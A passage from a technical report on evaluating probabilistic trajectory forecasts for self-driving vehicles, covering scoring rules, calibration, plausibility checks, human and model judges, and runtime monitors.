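Forecasts of rare events take many more passes to test. Suppose a forecaster gives turning a probability of 1 per cent, and an engineer suspects that this is too high because cars never turn there. If 1 per cent is correct, the chance of seeing no turn in $n$ passes is $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5 per cent at $n=299$. The engineer therefore needs about 300 passes without a turn to reject the 1 per cent rate at the usual 5 per cent level. Rejecting a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

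A probability that is too low is more dangerous and just as hard to detect. If 1 per cent of cars turn, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first hundred will. In that case, a forecaster that gave turning a probability of only 0.1 per cent will have a better log loss than one that gave the correct 1 per cent.

Forecasts in crashes such as Zoox's are even harder to judge, because investigators usually examine a forecast only after something has gone wrong. By then, even a forecast that correctly gave the outcome a 1 per cent chance looks like a mistake.

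### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule $S(P,y)$ assigns a penalty to a forecast distribution $P$ when the outcome is $y$. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, use the standard definition. A rule is *proper* if the true distribution $P_0$ has the lowest expected penalty, or ties for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_0}[S(P_0,y)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_0}[S(P,y)]\quad\text{for every } P.$$

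A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the true distribution has a lower expected penalty than every other distribution, so developers can't improve their expected score by distorting the probabilities. This holds only on average, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a single observed path can still favour a wrong distribution by chance.

Log loss is strictly proper. If $q_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $p_k$ the forecast one, a forecaster's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

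$$\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. For B the excess is 0.78. The other 0.61 comes from the unpredictability of the junction, and A has it too.

Best-of-$K$ error is not strictly proper, since it gave A and B the same score. It can even prefer a wrong distribution when a forecaster outputs $K$ random draws instead of a fixed list of modes, as Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, proved. At the junction, let $q=0.7$ be the true probability of going straight and $p$ the forecaster's. If a miss costs 1, the expected error is

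$$q(1-p)^K+(1-q)p^K.$$

| Number of draws $K$ | Value of $p$ with the lowest expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 20 | 51% |

A model that predicts each path with its true probability scores best only with two draws. With one draw, always predicting the likelier path scores best. With many draws, the best score comes from covering both paths almost equally, however unlikely one of them is.

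Training a model to minimise the error of the closest of many draws has a similar effect. Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that this leads to roughly the square root of the true probability density, so a position a hundred times less likely than another gets a density only about ten times lower. Best-of-$K$ scoring does not penalise the other paths as long as one is close. *The Importance of Prior Knowledge in Precise Multimodal Prediction* (2020) reports a model whose distribution included the recorded future but also highly implausible paths, some off the map.

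Brier-minFDE, the Argoverse 2 score that adds $(1-p_k)^2$ for the best mode, does separate A from B, giving them 0.21 and 0.29. But with three modes it is no longer proper, meaning that stating the true probabilities no longer gives the best expected score. Suppose the true probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the forecaster predicts all three paths correctly. Stating those probabilities gives an average penalty of 0.400, while stating 61, 36 and 3 per cent gives 0.387. A developer could therefore improve the score by giving almost no probability to an outcome that happens one time in five. The full Brier score avoids this by also penalising the probabilities given to modes that did not happen.

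### The energy score

Log loss requires a probability density, and some forecasters output only sample paths. It also becomes infinite if something happens to which the forecaster gave no probability at all. Shahroudi and colleagues recommend the *energy score* instead:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the forecast, and a lower score is better. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the recorded future. The second term lowers the score for forecasts with more spread. Without it, a forecast that was too narrow would score best. The energy score is strictly proper, and *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals, uses it as its main criterion.

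If the junction's two end points are 10 metres apart, the energy score of an end-point forecast is $10(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is again the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A's average score is 2.1 metres and B's is 2.9 metres.

In *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi and Kull tested the energy score on simulated paths whose true distribution they knew. Average and final displacement errors were lowest for forecasts with too little spread, whereas the energy score was best for forecasts with the correct spread. When they drew 300 paths instead of 50 from the same forecast, the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) fell by four-fifths, although the forecast had not improved, while the energy score changed by about 2 per cent.

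Shahroudi and colleagues then scored existing pedestrian forecasters on the ETH and UCY recordings, using three ways of selecting paths from each. These are the averages for two of them.

| Forecaster | Selection of paths | minADE | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | Random | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| STGCNN | Evenly spread | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| STGCNN | By a trained network | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| SGCN | Random | 0.35 | 0.82 |
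| SGCN | Evenly spread | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| SGCN | By a trained network | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Replacing evenly spread paths with a trained network's selection cut SGCN's minADE by more than a quarter but left its energy score unchanged. STGCNN's energy score got worse. The network had apparently learned to place paths so that one would be close to the recorded path, without describing the probabilities any better. For a third forecaster, PECNet, both measures improved.

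*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) cites criticism that the energy score hardly responds to errors in how the parts of a forecast depend on one another, such as a car's positions at one and three seconds. When calculating the score, Shahroudi and colleagues average the second term over all $K^2$ pairs of draws, including each draw paired with itself. Zhou and colleagues show that this adds $\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert/2K$ to the expected score, which penalizes spread most when there are few draws. Dividing the sum over pairs by $K(K-1)$ instead of $K^2$ removes this penalty.

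For safety, rare events are the larger concern. At the junction, a wrong probability raises the expected energy score by $10(p-q)^2$ metres, where $p$ and $q$ are the forecast and true probabilities of turning. If 1 per cent of cars turn and a forecaster assigns turning zero probability, its expected score rises by only one millimetre, whereas its log loss would become infinite the first time a car turned. With unlimited data, a strictly proper scoring rule ranks the true distribution first, but in a real test the margin can be too small to detect.

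Even a good scoring rule can't make up for a poor model. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple car-following model to repeated drives by 11 people. They got better results when they chose its randomness by the energy score than by three error-based criteria, but the model's 90 per cent bands still contained only 42 per cent of new measurements.

### Calibration on average and in unusual cases

Calibration can be checked without knowing the true chance in any single case. In the example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days for which a weather forecaster predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain.

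Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications*, applied this to pedestrians. If a forecaster gives regions a 90 per cent chance of containing the pedestrian, the recorded position should fall inside them in 90 per cent of cases. They measured the gap between stated and observed percentages at 99 probability levels and every time step. Average reliability is 100 per cent minus the average gap, and minimum reliability is 100 per cent minus the largest gap. The table shows their results for ETH and UCY, with the minADE in metres for 20 paths.

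| Forecaster | minADE | Average reliability | Minimum reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 | 65% | 31% |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 | 83% | 63% |
| MID | 0.21 | 85% | 66% |
| FlowChain | 0.29 | 87% | 62% |
| Hetzel and colleagues' model | 0.26 | 91% | 73% |

Trajectron++ and FlowChain had nearly the same displacement error but very different calibration. None of the five models reached the levels that Hetzel and colleagues require of a reliable system, 95 per cent on average and 90 per cent at worst.

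Their own model did better on traffic recordings. When they trained it on recordings from one German intersection, its average reliability was 96.5 per cent there and above 93 per cent on two other datasets, inD and nuScenes, but its minimum reliability fell from 93 to about 70 per cent. Some of its probabilities were therefore wrong by about 30 percentage points, although this barely showed in the average.

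An average over all situations can hide even larger errors. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a junction and a forecaster gives each a 30 per cent chance of turning. Roadworks block the way ahead for 50 of them, and all 50 turn, as do 250 of the other 950. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, because 300 of the 1,000 cars turn. But its probability is 70 percentage points too low for the cars at the roadworks. Those forecasts were faulty if the forecaster's input included the barriers.

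The usual summary, the *expected calibration error*, would be zero in this example. It groups $N$ forecasts into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b-\bar p_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average stated probability and $f_b$ the observed frequency. All 1,000 forecasts fall into one bin, and the gap in that bin is zero.

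*CoSel* (2026) gives a more realistic example from 5,962 frames of simulated driving. With only the ego vehicle's own detections, the calibration error of the mode probabilities was 0.013. The same system estimated the collision risk of 15 constant-speed paths in each frame, and 7.1 per cent of the paths it rated as risk-free hit another road user. Adding detections from roadside sensors reduced this share to 2.9 per cent, so the ego vehicle had probably failed to detect many of the road users that those paths hit. Checking the calibration of mode probabilities can't reveal these missed detections, because an undetected road user has no modes to check.

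Engineers often correct probabilities after training by replacing each stated probability with the frequency they observed for it. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) found that this reduced calibration error for lane changes without reducing accuracy. This correction would not help at the roadworks, because it changes every 30 per cent forecast in the same way. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), forecasters often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in novel or interactive ones. A single correction for both kinds of scene would therefore make the stated uncertainty less accurate in one of them.

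### Pooling similar situations

An engineer can estimate the chance that someone will turn in a given kind of situation by collecting recordings of similar situations and counting how often people turned. The estimate depends on which recordings the engineer treats as similar.

If the engineer describes each scene by ten features, such as speed and distance to the junction, and splits each feature into three ranges, there are $3^{10}=59,049$ classes. Even if the 250,000 scenes in Argoverse 2 were spread evenly, each class would contain about four, compared with the 300 needed to rule out a 1 per cent rate. Using fewer features makes the classes larger, but each class then mixes situations in which people behave differently, as in the roadworks example.

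Training relies on the same kind of assumption. As *What Happens Next?* (2025) explains, a model trained on one future for each starting point has to infer the alternatives from similar training examples. *MMCM* (2025), which evaluates forecasts of human body movement, states the assumption explicitly. It assigns several "pseudo" futures to each past motion and assumes that they cover everything possible if the dataset is large enough. This is a strong assumption for traffic, where the outcome may depend on a signal, a glance or a driver's habits. Even if the futures cover everything possible, their frequencies could be wrong.

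Zhou and colleagues' data show how much driving habits can matter. Their 11 drivers each followed a lead car through the same speed programme up to 12 times. Differences between drivers accounted for 75 per cent of the variance left after fitting the model, and differences between one driver's runs for 25 per cent. Pooling the drivers therefore gives a spread about twice as wide as the typical spread for one person. That spread is right for a forecaster that cannot tell the drivers apart, but too wide for one that could recognise a driver's style from the previous few seconds. The experiment used one site and one speed programme, so the proportions could differ in ordinary traffic.

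Which situations count as alike also depends on whether the engineer is judging the forecaster or the whole vehicle. Grouping cyclists by position and speed puts those who raise an arm to signal with those who don't. This is a fair way to test a forecaster that receives only tracks, but not a vehicle whose cameras could detect the signal.

Pooling similar recordings helps least with the unusual situations that matter most for safety, because few or no recordings resemble them. The engineer can include less similar ones to get enough cases, but must then assume that people in the unusual situation behave like people in ordinary ones.

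### Several futures for one scene

*Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) notes that evaluating a forecast distribution requires a true distribution to compare it with, which real recordings such as the Stanford Drone Dataset don't provide. In a simulator, the engineer knows the true distribution or can estimate it by running the same scene repeatedly, and 300 runs are easy to obtain.

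The frequencies of simulated futures come from the simulator's rules. If its designer makes 30 per cent of cars turn, a forecaster that gives turning a 30 per cent probability has learned that rule, which may not match real traffic. The engineer has to assume that the simulated and real scenes are alike both in what people can do and in how often they do it. Checking how often requires frequencies from real traffic, which were missing in the first place. *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023), a survey, also found that synthetic datasets could test only simple and unrealistic interactions.

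Continuations produced by people are somewhat less artificial. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt seven filmed locations in a driving simulator. Annotators watched the first five seconds of a scene, then steered one pedestrian to a given destination without hitting anyone. The resulting dataset, Forking Paths, has 750 continuations for 127 pedestrians, or about six each.

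These continuations show where a pedestrian could go, but not how likely each route is. Liang and colleagues chose the destinations, about three per pedestrian, and told the annotators which one to reach. If two annotators steer the pedestrian to a parked car and two to a doorway, they are following instructions, so the even split is no reason to give either destination a 50 per cent chance. The other people in the scene also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the pedestrian the annotator controlled.

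The dataset is better suited to finding omissions. If an annotator reached a destination by a natural route and the forecaster has no path near it, the forecaster has left out a possible future, though perhaps a very unlikely one. This test relies on the chosen destinations including all the important ones.

If annotators chose their own destinations, their choices would provide frequencies, but only for people steering a figure on a screen, with no errand to run and no risk of injury. Six continuations per scene would also be too few. If one person in ten would step into the road, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of the six continuations would include it.

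## Checks for plausibility: roads, physics, rules and human judgement

A single recording rarely shows whether a forecast was reasonable, but engineers can examine the forecast itself. For example, a predicted car path that runs through a building is faulty regardless of where the car actually went. Engineers can compare a path with the map, the physical limits of a vehicle or human body, the traffic rules, or the opinion of a person or a language model. Each of these checks also rejects some paths that people really take.

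### Roads and lanes

The simplest check is whether every forecast position lies in the map's drivable area. This catches forecasts that run straight off the road, like those in the scene-bending experiments. It also rejects correct forecasts of a car pulling onto a verge or turning into a driveway missing from the map.

The check also accepts many faulty forecasts. Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023) point out in *CRITERIA* that the usual versions accept the whole road surface, including lanes that run the other way. All five forecasting models they tested on Argoverse scored about 99 per cent on this check, so it barely distinguished between them.

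Their benchmark adds a test of direction. It compares the path's direction over its last three time steps with the direction of the lanes at those positions. If $\Delta\Theta$ is the difference in radians, the agreement is

$$C=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\Delta\Theta}{\pi}\right),$$

and the path passes if $C$ exceeds 0.5 for the best-matching lane, meaning that the two directions differ by less than 90 degrees. This catches most wrong-way paths. It also rejects a driver who moves into the oncoming lane to get past a parked lorry, if the forecast ends before the driver has moved back. At a junction, where lanes cross in several directions, almost any path will be within 90 degrees of one of them. The test is therefore weak in places where the choice of direction matters most.

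### Acceleration and curvature

The third CRITERIA test requires acceleration along the path to be between −2 and 1.47 m/s², a range that Chen and colleagues chose to represent normal driving. The test catches paths that speed up or slow down implausibly, but it also rejects forecasts of emergency braking, which are particularly important for a vehicle following behind. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², but only 14 metres in an emergency stop at 7 m/s².

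CRITERIA has no limit on curvature, so a path with an impossibly sharp bend can pass. A curvature check uses the change in heading between forecast positions to estimate how sharply the path bends, then applies a friction limit like the one in the scene-bending experiments.

The result depends heavily on how closely spaced the positions are. With a forecast position every tenth of a second and a limit on sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², as in those experiments, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may change heading by at most 4 degrees per step. Moving one position 5 centimetres sideways changes the heading by almost 6 degrees, so a path that is right to within centimetres fails. If the positions are half a second apart, the same 5 centimetres add only 0.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At walking pace, the same limit would allow a turn with a radius of less than a metre, which is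 tighter than any ordinary car can steer, so the check also needs a minimum turning radius.

Physical limits are the best grounds for rejecting a path outright, but only if they fit the object. The towed pickup in Phoenix travelled at an angle to the direction it was pointing. A check designed for a pickup being driven normally would have rejected the correct forecast.

### What CRITERIA found

Chen and colleagues call a path admissible if it passes all three tests. The table shows each forecaster's percentage of admissible paths and its minFDE in metres over a three-second horizon. In the figures for all scenes, difficult scenes count for more.

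| Forecaster | minFDE | Admissible, all scenes | Admissible, hardest long turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | 1.73 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| LaneGCN | 1.08 | 83.0 | 73.4 |
| MMTransformer | 1.08 | 82.1 | 73.1 |
| FTGN | 1.08 | 81.6 | 70.9 |
| HiVT | 0.96 | 81.2 | 70.6 |

HiVT, the most accurate forecaster, had the fewest admissible paths. TNT, the least accurate, had the most, probably because it picks its end points from lane centre lines. HiVT had the highest share of admissible paths in every category of easy scene, so its poor overall result comes from the harder scenes.

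The percentages need caution. Chen and colleagues report that 83 per cent of LaneGCN's paths passed all three tests, but in their separate results for each test, only 54 per cent passed the direction test. The two figures can't describe the same set of paths, because any path that passed all three tests also passed the direction test. The paper does not explain the difference.

CRITERIA also measures how varied a forecaster's modes are. One measure is the average angle between every pair of paths, treating each path as a straight line from its start to its end. The other compares the distance each pair of paths covers at each time step, after shortening any path that exceeds the acceleration limits. Measuring direction and speed separately is useful because a forecaster may predict six speeds along one route and no turns.

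However, low diversity is better than a wide spread when a car on an empty straight road has nowhere to turn. In easy scenes with long, straight drives, HiVT's modes were only 0.22 degrees apart on average, and 98.5 per cent were admissible. The measures also ignore the modes' probabilities, so a forecaster can score well with varied paths while assigning almost no probability to the most likely one.

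### Collisions and traffic rules

A collision check places a box at each road user's forecast position and tests for overlaps at every time step. The check makes sense only for joint forecasts, which specify which paths belong together. If a forecaster instead gives each of two merging cars one path for going first and one for yielding, without pairing them, all four paths are reasonable even though the two "going first" paths collide.

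An overlap between a forecast and the ego vehicle's plan is even harder to interpret. *PiP* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2020) produces a separate forecast for each plan the ego vehicle is considering, because other drivers react to what it does. If the ego vehicle merges firmly, the car behind may slow down, but a forecast made without the plan may show that car keeping its speed and hitting the ego vehicle. That forecast may have been reasonable for an ego vehicle that stayed in its lane. If a pedestrian is about to step in front of the vehicle, however, the forecast should overlap with the plan, and the overlap is the reason to brake.

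Rule checks have the same difficulty. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the 2025 version of Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic counts vehicles that run red lights. This catches forecasters that ignore traffic lights, but some real drivers run red lights too.

Rock, Bleher and colleagues, in *On the Way to Reliable Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic*, averaged five measures into one plausibility score: the largest deviation from the path, whether the forecast leaves the road, how far it does so, whether it hits anyone, and how close it comes to others. They wanted to separate "false-bad" forecasts from "plausible-bad" ones. A plausible-bad forecast, in which a car waits slightly too long before turning, can have the same displacement error as a false-bad one that leaves the road. At one German junction, two of their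 models had similarly large errors, and the score showed which one produced more reasonable paths.

However, averaging can give a seriously faulty forecast too high a score. A forecast in which one car drives into another could score zero on two of the five items and still get 60 per cent overall.

### Could a body walk this path?

Pedestrians have no lanes and few rules, but their forecast paths can be checked against what a human body can do. In *Physical Plausibility-aware Trajectory Prediction via Locomotion Embodiment*, Taketsugu, Oba and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simulated human body could walk a forecast path, starting from the pedestrian's current pose. A control program moves the body's joints in a physics simulator and is rewarded for following the path with natural movements and little energy. If the path requires a sudden sharp turn, the body falls behind or falls over,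 and the reward is low.

The simulator needs details that a camera can't supply reliably, such as how fast each joint is rotating. Taketsugu and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the LocoVal function, to estimate the reward from the path, the pose and the walking velocity. Across 200 simulated walks, its estimates correlated with the actual rewards at 0.85.

They then used it as a filter. It removes every path that scores below a threshold, but if every path does, it keeps the highest-scoring one. The table shows the effect on a forecaster called EqMotion, which produced 20 paths per pedestrian on the ETH and UCY recordings. The recordings are filmed from above, so this version worked without poses. The errors are average displacement errors in metres over all the paths in each group.

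| Threshold | Paths kept | Paths rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.12 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 7.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 3.96 |
| 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the filter removed paths that were wildly wrong. At 0.85, the rejected paths had exactly the same average error as the unfiltered set, which suggests that almost every path failed and the filter usually kept only the highest-scoring one. That path was on average slightly further from the recorded path than one picked at random. The score works well for removing absurd paths but seems to help little in choosing between sensible ones.

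Taketsugu and colleagues also found that a less plausible path was sometimes closer to the recorded one than more plausible alternatives. They attribute some of these cases to their main dataset, JTA, which is synthetic and includes recorded paths that a simulated body can't walk. But they add that real people also move in ways that score as implausible, such as when they get around an obstacle or another person. On JRDB, which contains real recordings, a strict threshold raised one forecaster's average error from 0.57 to 0.59 metres.

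The method assumes that the person is walking. Taketsugu and colleagues removed poses such as sitting and lying, along with badly estimated ones, which together made up about a fifth of the poses in the JRDB test set. The filter was not built to judge forecasts for a pedestrian who trips and falls into the road.

### People as forecasters

A plausible forecast is one that a competent observer could have made, so one test is to ask observers for their own forecasts. For *What Does a Good Prediction Look Like?* (2019), Wirth, Krane and colleagues showed 32 people 22 videos filmed from a test vehicle, each about ten seconds long. One pedestrian was marked in each video. When the video stopped, participants indicated where they expected that person to be 2.5 seconds later and how uncertain they were.

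People's forecasts of pedestrians' positions were less accurate on average than a neural network's, but people stated less uncertainty. They did slightly better than the network when they had to give only the direction. Wirth and colleagues concluded that people overestimate their ability to forecast pedestrians.

The participants' overconfidence is less certain than their forecasting errors. They rated their uncertainty from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted each rating into a spread in metres with a formula they had tuned by trial and error. A different formula could have made the same ratings look more cautious. Participants also marked positions on the image, where a small slip can mean a large distance on the ground if the pedestrian is far away.

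Even so, the study gives reason not to treat human forecasts as the correct answer. People may be more useful for judging which way someone is likely to go than exactly how far.

The second part of the study tested whether standard scores matched the researchers' visual judgement of the forecasts. The researchers had trained their network in several ways. One version was trained to reduce the largest error on each pedestrian's path, and another to reduce the average error. The first version's forecasts looked smoother and more sensible to them, but there was little difference between the two versions on three standard scores.

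A chi-squared goodness-of-fit test did. They divided each forecast distribution into ten elliptical rings, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing the pedestrian, and counted how many of the $N$ recorded positions fell into each ring. If $O_i$ is the count in ring $i$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{(O_i-N/10)^2}{N/10}.$$

With ten rings, a value above about 17 means that the forecast distribution doesn't fit at the 5 per cent level. The version trained on average errors scored between 300 and 600, and the other scored between 5 and 15. The test measures calibration, so the researchers had apparently noticed by eye that one model's uncertainty estimates were poor.

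### People as raters

Rating paths is easier than drawing them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving situations. For each rated situation, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths for the ego vehicle and scored them from 0 to 10. Each path started at 10 and lost 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

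A new path earns its score by its closeness to the rated ones. At 3 and 5 seconds, the method draws a box around each rated position. For a fast-moving vehicle at 5 seconds, the box extends 7.2 metres forwards and backwards and 1.8 metres to each side. A path inside the box gets the rater's score $s$. Outside it, the score is

$$s\times 0.1^{\,r-1},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the rated position divided by the size of the box, in whichever direction this ratio is larger. A path 2.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore scores 6.0 at that moment. The method takes the best result over the three rated paths, averages over the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

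Unlike displacement error, the rater score allows for more than one good answer. Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo, the two measures were only loosely related, and one of the systems with the lowest displacement errors had one of the poorer rater scores. The leading systems have similar rater scores. Xu and colleagues report 7.99 for their system, Poutine, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two others among the ten best published methods at 7.84 and 7.86.

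Because the minimum score is 4, a path that matches one the raters scored 2 gets the same score as a sensible path that is far from all three rated ones.

These ratings measure how well the ego vehicle would drive, so they can't simply be applied to forecasts of other road users. A rater rightly takes points off for speeding, but if a car is already speeding, the forecast should probably show it continuing to speed. The raters could also see what everyone else in the scene did next, which helps in judging whether a manoeuvre would have been safe. But someone judging whether a forecast was reasonable must not see the outcome.

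### Realism of simulated traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) scores simulated road users on realism, which it defines as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. For every recorded scene, the simulator produces 32 versions of what happens next. The benchmark compares these versions with the recorded future using features of the motion instead of positions.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine features. Four describe movement: speed, acceleration, turning rate, and how fast the turning rate changes. Three concern other road users: the distance to the nearest one, the time to a collision, and whether one occurs. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the vehicle leaves the road. For each feature, the evaluator calculates the probability of the recorded value, given the 32 simulated ones. Collisions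 and leaving the road typically count double, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

Unlike a fixed rule, this score can reward a simulator for leaving the road. If the recorded car drove onto the verge, a simulator whose cars sometimes do so gets a better score for that scene than one whose cars never do. But an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening will usually not appear in any of the 32 versions. Because the features are scored separately, a simulator can also get each one right on average and still combine them badly, for instance by braking at the wrong moment.

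### Language models as judges

Language models that can also read images could in principle detect when a rule doesn't apply. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,083 short clips of human driving. Annotators had judged the driving reasonable for the circumstances in 76.7 per cent of the clips. The table compares several automated judges with the annotators. AUC is the probability, in per cent, that a judge gives a randomly chosen reasonable clip a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so 50 is no better than chance.

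| Judge | Accuracy, % | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every clip reasonable | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| EPDMS, a standard set of driving rules | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 48.6 |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | 83.5 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy looks good, but it was no better than a baseline that labels every clip reasonable, and the model's AUC was at chance level. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

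In DriveJudge, a fine-tuned model looks at the camera images and a map view and selects which of seven rules are useful in that scene, such as keeping to the lane, making progress or avoiding collisions. Ordinary code then measures whether the vehicle followed those rules. In one clip, the driver moved into the opposite lane to get around roadworks. EPDMS penalised this heavily, while DriveJudge ignored the lane rules and gave full marks. When Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of model to give a score without the measuring code, its AUC was 68.7, compared with 78.0 for the smaller version of DriveJudge. They attribute the gap to the model's difficulty in judging exact distances.

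*STRIDE* (2026), which checks whether simulated pedestrian movements match a written description, uses a similar division. In one test, GPT-5.2 received summary figures for a simulated evacuation and had to pick the matching description from a shuffled list, but its answers were noisy and biased. STRIDE instead breaks the description into questions and answers them with fixed measurements of the pedestrians' movements.

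Neither system judges forecasts of real traffic. To do so, DriveJudge would have to assess whether a particular driver might attempt a manoeuvre, more than whether the manoeuvre is good driving.

### When the implausible path comes true

Road users sometimes leave the road or break rules, and vehicles get towed, so a filter that deletes implausible paths will sometimes delete the correct one. Xu and colleagues note that partly leaving the road can be reasonable in an emergency.

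For their full dataset, Sun and colleagues searched recordings of human driving for segments that scored badly on the standard rules and cut them into 33,577 two-second windows. Annotators judged the driving reasonable in 84.7 per cent of the windows, so a low score is weak evidence of bad driving. This figure is not the share of all driving that the rules misjudge, because the windows come only from segments with low scores.

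The remaining 15.3 per cent are a bigger problem for filters. They include a driver who ran a red light and one who cut a corner through the oncoming lane. Annotators were right to call this driving unreasonable, but it happened, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would delete the correct forecast for both drivers.

One reply is to make an implausible path less probable instead of removing it. If mode $k$ has probability $p_k$, the engineer multiplies it by a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1 and rescales:

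$$p_k'=\frac{w_k\,p_k}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$

Suppose three modes have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the third goes the wrong way down a street. Multiplying the third mode's probability by a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 1.1 per cent once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100, whereas deleting the mode reduces it to zero. The engineer can estimate the weight from recordings. If wrong-way paths receive 5 per cent of the probability on average but occur in only 0.5 per cent of cases, a weight of about 0.1 corrects this. The estimate will be poor if the recordings contain few examples of the behaviour.

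A wrong-way path with a lowered probability will still disappear if the software later keeps only the five or six most probable modes. The engineer can prevent this by reserving a place for dangerous but unlikely paths.

Another option is to discourage implausible paths during training. Taketsugu and colleagues added a penalty based on the LocoVal score to the usual loss. The average error of a single-path forecaster fell from 1.11 to 0.97 metres on JTA and from 0.40 to 0.37 metres on JRDB. With several paths per pedestrian, the number of low-scoring paths on JTA fell by 47 per cent. The forecaster could still produce an odd path when the evidence supported one. When they trained on the penalty alone, the error was 3.52 metres, because a path can be walkable without leading where the person is going.

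Engineers can also apply the checks to a whole test set without removing any path. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that human road users almost never collide or leave the road, which is false for some individuals but reasonable as an average. If recorded drivers leave the road in 0.5 per cent of cases and a forecaster gives such paths 5 per cent of the probability, many of its forecasts must be faulty, even though no single off-road path proves it. A rate well below 0.5 per cent would also be a warning, because the forecaster would be underestimating how often people leave the road.

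## Detecting unreliable forecasts while driving

A forecast that a cyclist will follow a smooth, legal path straight ahead passes every check on roads, physics and rules, even if the cyclist is about to turn. A *runtime monitor* is software that judges during driving whether the vehicle can rely on the current forecast. It can use other evidence, but much of that evidence arrives late.

When the forecaster outputs a six-second path, the monitor has the road user's past track, the map, the forecast and the network's internal values. A tenth of a second later, it can compare the first forecast position with the observed one, but it must wait the full six seconds to calculate the displacement error over the whole path. By then, at 50 km/h, the vehicle has travelled 83 metres and replaced the forecast many times.

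### Warning signs available at once

One early sign is disagreement between models. Engineers train several copies of a forecaster from different random starting points and run them all on the same scene. This group is called an ensemble. If copy $j$ of $M$ forecasts a position with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined forecast is

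$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma_j^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first sum measures the unpredictability in the copies' own forecasts, and the second measures how much the copies disagree. At a familiar junction where half the cyclists turn, well-trained copies all forecast a similarly wide spread of paths, so they disagree little. On a road unlike any in the training data, the copies may or may not disagree. If they all learned to extend past motion, they will all forecast a path that runs straight off the road at a bend.

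Another sign of an unreliable forecast is that the encoder's internal summary of the scene is unusual. Engineers can fit a probability distribution to the encoder's summaries of the training scenes, and the monitor raises an alarm when the summary of a new scene falls where the density is low. The monitor can miss an unusual scene because the encoder was trained to keep information that helps with forecasting, and it may have discarded what makes the scene unusual.

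Researchers usually compare such monitors by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the DriveJudge comparison. Here it measures the probability that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so guessing again gives 50 per cent. *Forecasting the Past* reports results on the Shifts dataset, where the unfamiliar scenes involve new cities and bad weather. Two ensembles of five networks scored 52.1 and 50.9 per cent, no better than single networks of the same kinds. A density method scored 56.8 per cent.

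Ensembles are also slow. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) measured 38.7 milliseconds for an ensemble and 5.1 milliseconds for a single forecaster with a monitor that only tracks the forecaster's errors.

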